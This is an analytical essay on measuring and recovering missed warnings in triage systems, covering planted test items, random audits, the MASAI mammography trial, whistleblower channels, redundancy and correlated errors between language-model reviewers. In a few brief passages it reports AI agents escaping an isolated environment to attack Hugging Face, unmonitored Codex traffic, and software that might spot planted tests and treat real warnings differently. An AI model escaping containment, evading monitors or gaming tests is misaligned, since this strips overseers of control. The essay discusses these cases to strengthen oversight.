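With more than two channels or reviewers, an estimator devised by the statistician Anne Chao uses the number of problems found only once or twice to estimate how many were missed. If f₁ problems were found exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, its simplest form gives a minimum of about f₁²/(2f₂) missed problems. For 30 found once and 20 found twice, that is about 23. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applied versions of the estimator to document review. In simulations, a cautious rule based on the 95% confidence interval reached about the same recall as earlier methods and saved reviewers more work. The estimator can't account for problems that every reviewer is bound to miss, because they don't affect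 f₁ or f₂.

### Planting warnings

Airports measure misses more directly. In threat-image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. The supervisor knows how many weapons the software added, so the share that screeners caught measures their sensitivity.

A triage team can do the same by adding invented warnings to the intake. If it plants 50 and 45 reach an analyst, sensitivity for that kind of warning is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. This takes far less work than rereading 135,000 discards.

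The result applies only to the kinds of threat that somebody thought to plant. Canale's detection setup, for example, found 88% of attacks of familiar types but only 17% of others, so a test that planted only familiar types would have estimated its sensitivity at 88%. If a fifth of real attacks were of other types, the true figure would have been about 74%. The team can narrow the gap by asking outsiders to write some of the invented warnings, but outsiders can't plant a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

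Planted items can also check the people who do the rereading. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect makes audits less reliable, because real problems are much rarer than 1% among discarded items.

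If the auditors in the earlier example recognized only 70% of the real problems they read, their clean sample of 3,000 would allow for about 1,430 missed problems instead of 1,000. They can't work out their recognition rate from a sample in which they found nothing. They could measure it by mixing in known problems, which would probably also keep them more alert.

### Replay and random pass-through

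An organization can also run the records of a past incident through its current triage system to see whether, and how early, it raises an alarm. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face attack and said in October 2026 that its new monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A replay tests the system on one known failure. It can't give a false-negative rate, because the organization has records only of the incidents it eventually discovered.

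In random pass-through, the triage system sends a fixed share of the current items it would have discarded, chosen at random, to the next stage of review. Diario TI reports that OpenAI passes on a random 5% of the activity its first screening doesn't flag, partly because the company is still assessing whether that screening recognizes unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. At a rate of 5%, each real problem found represents about 20, so three in a month would suggest about 60.

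Passing a random sample of discarded warnings to the next stage is a random audit done early, so somebody finds out about a missed problem while there may still be time to act. As with a later audit, a small sample will catch few of the misses. If the screening missed ten problems a month, a 5% sample would contain one every two months on average. The estimate also counts only the misses that the next stage recognizes, so it may be too low, especially if that stage is another AI model with similar weaknesses.

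### Waiting for the outcome: the MASAI trial

Some missed warnings can be discovered later. A cancer that screening overlooks often causes symptoms eventually, so doctors can count the women who are diagnosed after a clear mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used this count to test AI triage, and it is probably the best evidence that triage can save work without missing more cases.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists in the AI group did about 44% fewer readings.

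*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome for 105,915 women randomly assigned to the trial's two groups. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
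|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group's interval cancer rate could be at most 20% higher than the other group's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this limit. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower with AI to 18% higher.

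The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. Based on the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, and there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers, while the number missed fell only slightly. Some of the extra cancers found may otherwise have surfaced years later or never caused harm. The small fall in interval cancers could be due to chance.

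Waiting for symptoms is a weaker check than examining everyone. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test for blood clots. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Using a weaker check for negative results makes a test look better than it is. MASAI used the same follow-up for both groups, so the comparison between them is fair even if both sensitivity estimates are too high.

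The MASAI trial shows that one radiologist plus software can replace two radiologists in reading mammograms. It does not justify closing items unread, because at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those the software rated least suspicious. Breast cancer also usually becomes apparent within a few years, but an intruder who copies a company's files and leaves may never be noticed, so a security team that waited for visible harm would undercount its misses. The team could still divide its alerts at random between two triage methods and compare the harm it discovers, but it would need a great many alerts. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to compare fewer than 200 interval cancers.

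### Intezer's low-severity alerts

The security vendor Intezer took a more direct approach by having its software investigate all of more than 25 million alerts from its customers, including those labelled low-severity or informational, which most teams never open. This avoids verification bias because the software examined every alert regardless of its label. The company estimates from these results that a typical organization leaves about 50 real threats a year uninvestigated.

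The arithmetic behind that number is muddled. The Hacker News, a security news site, writes that an average organization has 450,000 alerts a year and that 1% of them is "roughly 54 real threats", but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The 1% was originally a share of confirmed incidents, so 54 would be right if the organization had about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, or 1.2% of its alerts. That is possible, but neither page gives the number of confirmed incidents.

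Intezer also uses nearly the same percentage for two different things. It says that nearly 2% of confirmed endpoint incidents began as low-severity alerts, and later that 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents. The second figure is an elusion rate. If even 10,000 of an organization's 450,000 alerts were low-severity endpoint alerts, that rate would mean 190 missed incidents a year, nearly four times Intezer's own total for alerts of every kind.

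The verdicts came from Intezer's own product, for which the company claims 98% accuracy. An error rate of 2% is too high for measuring something that occurs in 1.9% of cases. If the software mistook 1% of harmless alerts for real incidents, those errors would account for about half of the incidents it reported. Intezer is probably right that low-severity alerts hide some real attacks, but an independent team would have to recheck a sample before anyone could rely on the number.

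### Who draws the sample, and who judges it

Who judges the discards matters just as much when an organization audits itself. If a copy of the triage software rereads them, it will make the same mistakes and report an elusion rate close to zero. A different model trained on the same analysts' decisions would repeat many of those mistakes. AACT's reported rate of 1.36% has a similar weakness, since it measures agreement with analysts. A better judge is a person who sees the original item without the software's score, verdict or summary. Mixing some escalated items into those under review also helps, because the judge then can't assume the software closed every item.

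The audit should be unpredictable for a similar reason. A manager who knows that auditors will look at the first week of each quarter can lower the threshold for that week. Software that recognizes planted warnings can pass them on and treat real ones differently. Someone outside the triage team should draw the sample at random after the software has made its decisions, and plant test warnings at irregular times.

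The auditors should also fix the sample size beforehand and publish every result. Suppose the company's software misses 1,000 problems a year. A random sample of 3,000 discards then has a 5% chance of containing none of them. If the company ran twelve such audits and reported only the best, it would have a 46% chance of getting at least one clean result. Lewis and colleagues prove that a milder version of this selection problem is common in document review, where teams check their estimate after every batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, true recall averages about 45% when the team stops.

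Even a well-drawn sample covers only items that the triage system received. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. They found that about 10% of the traffic it should have covered from Codex, the company's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they reported. An audit of discarded items would not have revealed this gap, because traffic that the monitor never processed would not be among its discards. The easiest check is to count items where they first arrive and compare that number with the total that triage escalated or closed.

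## Speak-up and whistleblower channels that bypass the intake

Rereading closed items can show an organization what its triage missed, but often too late to prevent the harm. A bypass channel lets the person who sent a warning immediately send it again to a decision-maker without going through the ordinary intake.

A bypass channel only helps when the warning came from a person who knows it got no response. A worried relative can call a second number, but a gas sensor can't report that software closed its alert. Bypass channels therefore mostly help recover lost warnings from people, including staff warnings about the triage software itself.

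### What makes a bypass real

A separate reporting channel achieves little if the same people run it. Reports should go to someone other than the person whose decision the sender disputes. Frenkel and colleagues described emails from the two OpenAI employees that reached senior executives, but those executives also wanted the models released on time.

The receiver should also be required to answer. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either of Leon Ray's memos about the shuttle's booster joints, and a sender who hears nothing can't tell whether the warning was considered and rejected or just lost. The sender needs protection from retaliation too, through a rule against it, anonymity or both. The receiver can't ask an anonymous sender questions unless the channel carries messages both ways.

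A speak-up channel must not share a filter with the ordinary intake. If a company's speak-up address runs through the same mail software as its other mail, a message from an unfamiliar sender may end up at the bottom of both queues.

### Formal dissent at the NRC and NASA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its employees and contractors file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. According to an NRC poster, the opinion can concern technical, legal or policy issues, and a separate procedure called non-concurrence covers positions still in draft. An early NRC directive, *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1997), provided for a special review panel and protection from "retaliation in any form". It also called for recognition of people whose dissent had contributed significantly to the agency's work.

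Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a case from the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator, and the owner asked for 21 days, then 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed differing opinions. A panel examines such an opinion and reports to a senior manager, so the agency judges disputes over its own decisions. Lochbaum's subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", suggests he was critical of the process.

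The speed of these channels also matters. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* reports that non-concurrence cases have historically taken 59 business days, or about 12 weeks. A review that long would outlast a 62-day permission. NRC (2023) introduced a rapid resolution process for differing opinions, and the later changes set target timelines.

Congress has also told the agency to keep the effect of a dissent on decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. This is sensible, because a panel that spends a year on a trivial point has less time for a serious one. But the dissenter and the agency often disagree about how significant the issue is. Rating its significance at the start is another round of triage, and the manager whose schedule is at stake should not do it.

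After the *Columbia* accident, NASA appointed engineers called technical authorities, whose funding and reporting line do not depend on the programme they check. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can also file a formal dissent, which goes up both the management and technical chains, if necessary to the administrator. In 1986 Stanley Reinartz could decide alone not to tell the shuttle programme manager about Thiokol's objections. A formal dissent takes that choice away from a manager in his position. Even so, about twenty years after the reform, staff told the Starliner investigators that leaders dismissed dissent. People may not use a formal route if they expect their dissent to fail and to be held against them.

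### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills, aged 13, died in 2021 after developing sepsis in an English hospital. Her family had repeatedly told staff that she was getting worse, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if she had been moved to intensive care earlier. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes the scheme that followed, in which staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. If a patient, relative or member of staff thinks the ward is not responding to a decline, they can call a dedicated number to request a rapid review by a different team.

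The scheme has most of the features of a real bypass. Under NHS England's *Martha’s Rule* core standards, the reviewing clinician must not be directly responsible for the patient's care, and someone must tell the caller the outcome. The caller doesn't need to name a diagnosis or meet a numerical threshold. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run the hospitals, have a contractual duty to put the scheme in place by 31 March 2027.

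The latest published totals cover September 2024 to July 2026. *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), a summary of the official data by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, gives 19,177 calls, of which 5,660 concerned acute deterioration. Among the deterioration calls, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 to another change in treatment. Together, these made up about 18% of all calls and 61% of those about deterioration. Some of the remaining calls uncovered delayed tests or problems with medication.

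Hospitals already triage deteriorating patients with an early warning score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) compares 2,255 deterioration calls with the scores recorded before them. In 1,816 of the calls (81%), the score would not have triggered a review, but 1,248 of those 1,816 led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

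The figures are good evidence that callers notice problems the score misses. They don't mean that the score misses 81% of deteriorating patients, though. When the score triggers a review, staff usually come and the family has no reason to call, so the calls are concentrated among cases it didn't flag.

NHS England also says early evidence suggests the rule is saving lives. This is plausible but harder to establish, because the data include no comparison group and the ward team might have made some of the same changes an hour later. The agency publishes the numbers as management information and advises caution in interpreting them.

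The Martha's Rule line has received few enough calls for people to answer them. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026 and a rollout to 221 sites, which is about eight calls per site that month. In a trial, the emergency departments of seven trusts received 69 calls over about seven months, and the trusts needed no extra clinical staff.

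The scheme shows signs of strain, though. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous critical care outreach nurse writes that their hospital had run a similar line for six years and typically received five to ten calls a month. As the national scheme became better known, people began calling about complaints and waiting times. The nurse wants clearer expectations and suitable routes for those other concerns. Without such routes, people with ordinary complaints have good reason to call this line, since it is the only one that somebody answers.

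### What the law requires

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. Employers with 50 or more workers must generally run an internal channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months from the acknowledgement to give feedback, which must include what they have done or plan to do and why. People can also report directly to a public authority, which can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

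In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most general AI models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. From 2 August 2026, the act extends the directive's protection to people who report such breaches. An engineer worried about a company's test still has to connect that concern to a breach of the law, which may be difficult if the test was dangerous but legal.

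California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further for the largest AI developers. They must provide an anonymous internal process for reporting serious dangers or violations of the act, update the sender every month, and show the reports and responses to officers and directors at least quarterly. But the law focuses on catastrophic risk and covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who noticed something odd might not qualify.

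A quarterly report can also arrive too late. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks after the unauthorized message board at OpenAI was first seen. With monthly updates, the sender would at least have learned sooner whether anyone was investigating.

These deadlines are useful because a sender who has heard nothing after seven days knows that something has gone wrong and can go elsewhere. An automatic "thank you for your report" would make the deadlines less useful, since it could arrive on time without anyone having read the report.

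### When the bypass gets its own queue

A hotline that receives enough messages becomes another intake with its own triage. The FBI's Public Access Line gives the public a direct route to investigators, but software now scores its tips and drafts summaries of its calls. Error rates for software that screens hotline messages are hard to find. The patient-message test described earlier, in which GPT-5.5 missed about two-thirds of the hazards, gives some idea of the risk. Software on a whistleblower line might do better or worse, but the company running the line should measure the software's error rate before letting it close any reports.

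A bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, can have the same problem even when no software screens the reports. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, found a flaw that could have let an attacker who had already compromised a ChatGPT user's device read the user's entire chat history and secretly interact with their browser sessions. According to the New York Times investigation carried by DT Next, Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report languished in OpenAI's official programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, all of whom responded.

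OpenAI fixed the flaw, acknowledged it in its release notes without giving details, and paid the group $500, which Wardle considered low for such a severe flaw. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised, but that describes what happened after Wardle reached his friends better than what happened before.

Wardle's account doesn't explain the delay. A person may have misjudged the report, or it may have sat unread behind hundreds of others. Either way, his bypass was informal and depended on knowing the right people, so a student who found the same flaw would probably have had to wait.

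People who receive such reports can be overwhelmed by useless ones. The open-source project curl, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 after a flood of useless reports, many of them written with AI. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project still welcomes valid reports but no longer pays for them.

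The incentive is easy to see. If a report has probability q of earning a reward W and costs c to produce, someone who cares only about money will send it when

q × W > c.

A bogus report with a 1% chance of earning $1,000 is worth $10 on average to its sender. Few people would spend two hours writing one for $10, but many might spend two minutes with a chatbot. Removing the reward eliminates this motive, but it also gives honest researchers less reason to spend a week looking for flaws.

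Banning AI would have been a worse solution. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that collects coverage of the decision, AI has also helped people write useful reports, and the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, knows of over a hundred that led to fixes. Asking senders to declare their use of AI didn't work for long, because people stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

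A flood of plausible but invented reports would do more damage to a speak-up channel than to curl's bug reporting. Curl's maintainers could test a claimed bug against the code, but a manager who gets an anonymous report that a safety test was falsified may need weeks to check it.

### Quotas, readers, reputation and replies

An open channel therefore tends to fill with reports until somebody sorts them. Organizations can slow this, and some ways of doing so lose fewer real warnings than others.

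A quota limits how much any one sender can submit. Suppose 980 people send one report a month each and 20 people send 200 each, making 4,980 reports. A limit of two per person cuts the total to 1,020 without affecting anyone who sent only one. But the limit fails if the 20 can open new accounts, as people banned by curl could do within a day. Quotas work better inside a company, which knows who its staff are. It could give each employee a few single-use codes for anonymous reports, provided it kept no record of who got which code. The limit should still be loose. Michael Williams complained repeatedly about the inhibited gas detectors on *Deepwater Horizon*, and a strict quota would have stopped him after the second.

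A named human reader gives the sender somebody to hold responsible. At 15 minutes a report, reading the 1,020 reports would take 255 hours a month, which is work for between one and two full-time people. Reading the original 4,980 would take about eight people. The reader also needs a deputy, because people go on holiday and change jobs. The CIA cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles arrived after the officer who had handled the matter had moved on.

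Ranking senders by reputation is tempting because it often works. In the NHS data to March 2026, calls from staff were far more likely than other calls to concern acute deterioration:

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share of the group's calls | Share of all deterioration calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% | 27% |
| Family and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% | 65% |
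| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% | 9% |

A hospital that answered only staff calls would double its precision but miss nearly three-quarters of the deterioration calls. On a busy night, it can reasonably use reputation to decide whom to call back first, as long as it calls everyone back. Ranking by reputation is more dangerous in a bug bounty, where the queue may never empty and a newcomer has no record.

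Guaranteed replies take the most time, but they also catch errors that the other methods miss. A useful reply states how the reader understood the warning, what they decided, and why. If the engineer at the water plant had received the reply "Thanks for confirming that Pump 4 runs without overheating", she would have seen at once that her condition about the cooling line was missing. At ten minutes each, replies to 1,020 reports would take another 170 hours a month, so an organization probably can't promise them on a channel open to everyone.

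When more reports arrive than the readers can handle, the organization could read a random sample in full and tell the other senders plainly that nobody has read theirs. Admitting this would be embarrassing, but senders who know their reports are unread can try another route while there is still time.

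## Redundant warning channels: when they help and when they fail

With a redundant channel, a warning travels by two routes from the start, so it can still arrive if one route fails and nobody notices. A hotline helps only if the sender realizes that the first route failed. Redundancy can therefore also protect a gas sensor's signal, which has no human sender to call a hotline.

### Landau's case for duplication

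The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for redundancy in government in a 1969 article. He began with an emergency landing he had experienced as a passenger, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Administrative reformers tended to treat overlap between agencies as waste, and Landau thought they were removing the same kind of backup from government.

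The arithmetic is on his side when channels fail independently. If each of n channels misses a warning with probability q, the chance that they all miss it is

qⁿ.

If warning channels fail independently and each misses 10% of warnings, two together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Each new channel costs about as much as the last but cuts the remaining misses by 90%. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) describes the opposite case, a process with 100 steps and no backups. If each step works 99% of the time, the whole process works only 37% of the time.

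A second channel also reveals faults in the first. If a warning arrives by only one of two routes, someone can ask what happened to it on the other. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's argument that an organization with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its errors. Capture-recapture estimates rely on the same kind of comparison between channels.

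Landau and Chisholm (1988) claimed in *The arrogance of optimism* that NASA "virtually guaranteed" the loss of *Challenger* when it made efficiency its standard. That seems too strong, because NASA did have redundancy. The joint that failed had a backup ring, and the launch went through several levels of review, but these safeguards failed together.

### Misses with a shared cause

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several redundant parts at once. Downer opens a paper on the limits of redundancy in aviation with a British Airways 747 that lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. The aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, which would have stopped a fifth engine too. Duplicate software helps even less, because two identical programs fail in the same way at the same time, as the computer science magazine cs4fn explains.

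Suppose that a share β of each channel's misses has a cause that affects every channel, and that the rest are independent. The joint miss rate is then about

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

If two channels each miss 10% of warnings and 30% of those misses are shared, they jointly miss 0.03 + 0.07², or about 3.5%, instead of 1%. A third channel lowers the joint miss rate only to 3.03%, and adding more channels can't lower it below 3%. Reducing the shared portion from 30% to 10% would lower the rate to 1.8% with just two channels. An organization with money for a third copy of its triage software would do better to spend it on making the second copy more different from the first.

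### Who has to agree

A second reviewer can also raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on who has to agree. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's argument by separating two errors that NASA could make, which were launching when it wasn't safe and delaying a launch that was safe. If every reviewer must consent, like switches in series, unsafe launches become rarer and needless delays more common. If one reviewer's consent is enough, like switches in parallel, unsafe launches become more common and needless delays rarer.

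In triage, the equivalent choice is whether one flag is enough to escalate. Take the imaginary SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, two of them from attacks, and give it several filters. Each catches 90% of attacks and wrongly escalates 1% of harmless alerts. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Attacks missed per year | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 73 | 100 |
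| Two filters, either of which can escalate | 7 | 199 |
| Two filters that must both agree to escalate | 139 | 1 |
| Three filters, any two of which can escalate | 20 | 3 |

A vote among three filters misses fewer attacks and raises fewer false alarms than a single filter. If the three filters shared 30% of each kind of mistake, they would miss about 32 attacks a year and raise about 31 false alarms a day. That is still much better than one filter, but the false alarms are ten times the number in the table.

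Reviewers who all depend on one messenger are not independent. Before *Challenger*'s final launch, a manager at Marshall decided not to tell the head of the shuttle programme about Thiokol's objections, so senior officials outside Marshall could not take them into account.

### Sagan's objections

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, criticized the optimistic arithmetic in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned against simply hiring more guards for nuclear sites after September 11, arguing that extra safeguards can disable each other, that people relax when they know others are on duty, and that backups encourage risk-taking.

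Safeguards can disable each other. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines, perhaps by fire. Suppose the aircraft can fly on one engine and each engine fails with a small probability p. The chance of losing the aircraft is p with one engine, about 0.8p with two, and about 1.2p with three, so adding a second engine lowers the risk, but adding a third raises it above that of a single engine. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis to settle on two engines for the 777. In a control room, an extra warning channel can do similar harm if its false alarms keep operators from noticing true ones from the channel that works.

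Sagan illustrated how people relax when they have colleagues by imagining guards who are each 75% effective alone and lose 15 percentage points for every colleague added. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56% and six stop none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data showed how strong the effect is. If each new colleague instead cut the guards' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, five guards would stop 92% of attacks. Bunn added that a larger force can post guards in pairs, which makes it harder for one corrupt guard to let attackers in.

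Better evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital and published the results in 2021. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 got an independent one. For more than 90% of the doses that required a double-check, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer to a dose calculation. Doses that received a required double-check did not have significantly fewer errors than those that missed it. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to.

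The hospital did not assign checks at random, so careful nurses may account for some of that last result. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well such checks work. But it is good evidence that requiring two people often fails to produce two separate judgments.

The evidence that backups encourage risk-taking is more mixed. Sagan cites research finding that safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings because parents left the bottles out. But a 1996 study by Gregory Rodgers estimated that child-resistant packaging had substantially reduced children's deaths from prescription medicines. Sagan also attributes the *Challenger* launch to overconfidence in the backup O-ring. That overconfidence probably contributed, but managers had other reasons to launch.

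Managers of triage software could easily lose the benefit of a second filter by raising the alert thresholds after adding it. Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks, and 30% of each filter's misses come from causes that affect both, while the rest are independent. Together, the filters miss about 3.5% of attacks. Reassured, the managers raise both thresholds to save time, until each filter misses 25%. The pair then misses about 10.6%, slightly more than the original filter did alone.

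Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three objections. Common-cause failure, modeled as attackers infiltrating the guard force, made additional guards counterproductive. Shirking alone only wasted effort, and risk-taking alone did not make the system backfire, though it left less margin for an attack. These results depend on the model's assumptions. In a conference version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, so the simulation could hardly have reproduced the collapse in Sagan's example.

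### Two warnings over Überlingen

Redundant channels can also fail when both detect a danger but give contrary instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were at the same altitude on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance computers on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the DHL crew followed the computer's, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

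Either channel alone would probably have prevented the collision. The controller didn't know what the computers had advised. German investigators found that the rules for pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified that pilots must follow the computer's advice. Japan had already raised the problem with the organization after a similar near miss between two airliners in January 2001.

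Maintenance work in Zurich had disabled two other safeguards that night, the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own system had alerted them to the danger, tried repeatedly to phone Zurich, but the backup line was faulty.

Organizations with two triage systems also need to decide in advance which one prevails when they disagree. A rule such as "escalate if either one flags it" determines which alerts a person sees, but engineers also need a rule for when one system recommends disconnecting a server and the other recommends leaving it on.

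### A second language model as reviewer

The cheapest way to check the warnings a language model has closed is to have a second model reread them. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

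Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A company that bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

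Newer results suggest the same thing but rest on less data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some wrong answers that each gave consistently when asked repeatedly, so a manager could not have spotted these errors by checking whether a model's answers varied. One of the comparisons had only about a dozen such questions, and the overlap there was not statistically significant.

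An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions out of about 12,000 that all 37 models got wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about three questions would have been missed by every model, even if each had got 80% of the questions wrong. But some questions are harder than others, and the models sometimes agreed because the answer key was wrong.

A triage manager needs to know what share of the first model's misses the second would also miss, and none of these figures measures that. Two models can give different wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, but if both close a real alert, they have made the same mistake.

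In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms ranked the same applicants with randomly chosen language models, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some were presumably poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so shared error explains only part of the gap.

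Two models' individual miss rates aren't enough to calculate how many of one model's misses the other would catch. In the test on patient messages described earlier, GPT-5.5 missed 112 of 165 hazards and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 116. Depending on how much their misses overlapped, Claude could have caught anywhere from none to 49 of the hazards that GPT-5.5 missed. If their misses were independent, it would have caught about 33. An organization can measure the overlap by giving both models the same set of known real warnings.

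Let r be the share of the first model's misses that the second also misses. In the imaginary SOC, where one filter misses 73 attacks a year, the second model would catch 73 × (1 − r) of them. That is about 66 if the models miss attacks independently (r = 10%) and about 15 if r is 80%. The second model would also raise about 99 false alarms a day among the closed alerts.

With these numbers, even a very similar second model can be worth running. At $5 for each false alarm, the extra checks cost about $180,000 a year, while each missed attack costs $50,000. The second model pays for itself if it catches four attacks that the first one missed, so r could be almost 95%. This assumes that the company hires someone to read the 99 extra alerts. If it gives them to analysts who are already behind, those analysts may miss more attacks than the second model finds.

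### Four ways to back up a triage system

A second model is only one option. The organization could also write a fixed rule, have people read a random sample, or send the unsorted items to another team. There seem to be no trials that compare all four, so the ratings in this table are judgments:

| Safeguard | Independence from the first model | Cost | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language model | Low to moderate, and hard to judge without a test | Low per item | High |
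| Fixed rule | Fairly high, but it misses whatever its writer did not foresee | Very low | Predictable and easy to limit |
| Random human sample | High, if readers don't see the model's verdict | High per item | Almost none |
| Raw feed to another team | Highest, if the team has its own tools and concerns | High, because the team has to sort it | High, unless the team takes only part of it |

A fixed rule might send every message that mentions a gas smell to a person, regardless of the model's output. Such a rule catches only the kinds of warning it was written for, but persuasive wording can't stop it from escalating a message, and retraining the model doesn't change it. Staff can also test it in an afternoon. It suits the few dangers that an organization can name in advance and must not miss.

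An analyst who rereads a random sample of 100 of the SOC's closed alerts each day will recover less than one of the 73 attacks missed each year. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to catch missed attacks, but it is useful for measurement, because over time it can reveal a fault that the two models and the rule all share.

Of the four channels, only a raw feed doesn't depend on how the first team sorts or summarizes its items. It is also the hardest to maintain. A second team that received 10,000 alerts a day would soon install triage software, and if it bought the same product, the two teams would miss the same attacks. The feed works better if the second team looks for something specific. A team that investigates fraud, for example, could take only the alerts that involve payment systems.

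### Different inputs, different owners and a named person

The inputs probably matter more than the choice of model. If two models read the same summary, neither can find a condition that the summary left out. The second model should at least read the original message, and preferably use another source. At the water plant described earlier, a temperature sensor on Pump 4 could warn of overheating even if every agent lost the engineer's caveat. Human reviewers should also work independently, so when two nurses check a dose, the second should calculate it before hearing the first nurse's answer.

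The channels should also be run by different people. A manager who controls both can raise both thresholds to shorten the queue, or set both to ignore an embarrassing complaint. If the same team maintains both, it may switch them off on the same night, as happened with the screen warning and the telephones in Zurich. Landau and Chisholm recommended having independent experts with no stake in a plan search it for faults.

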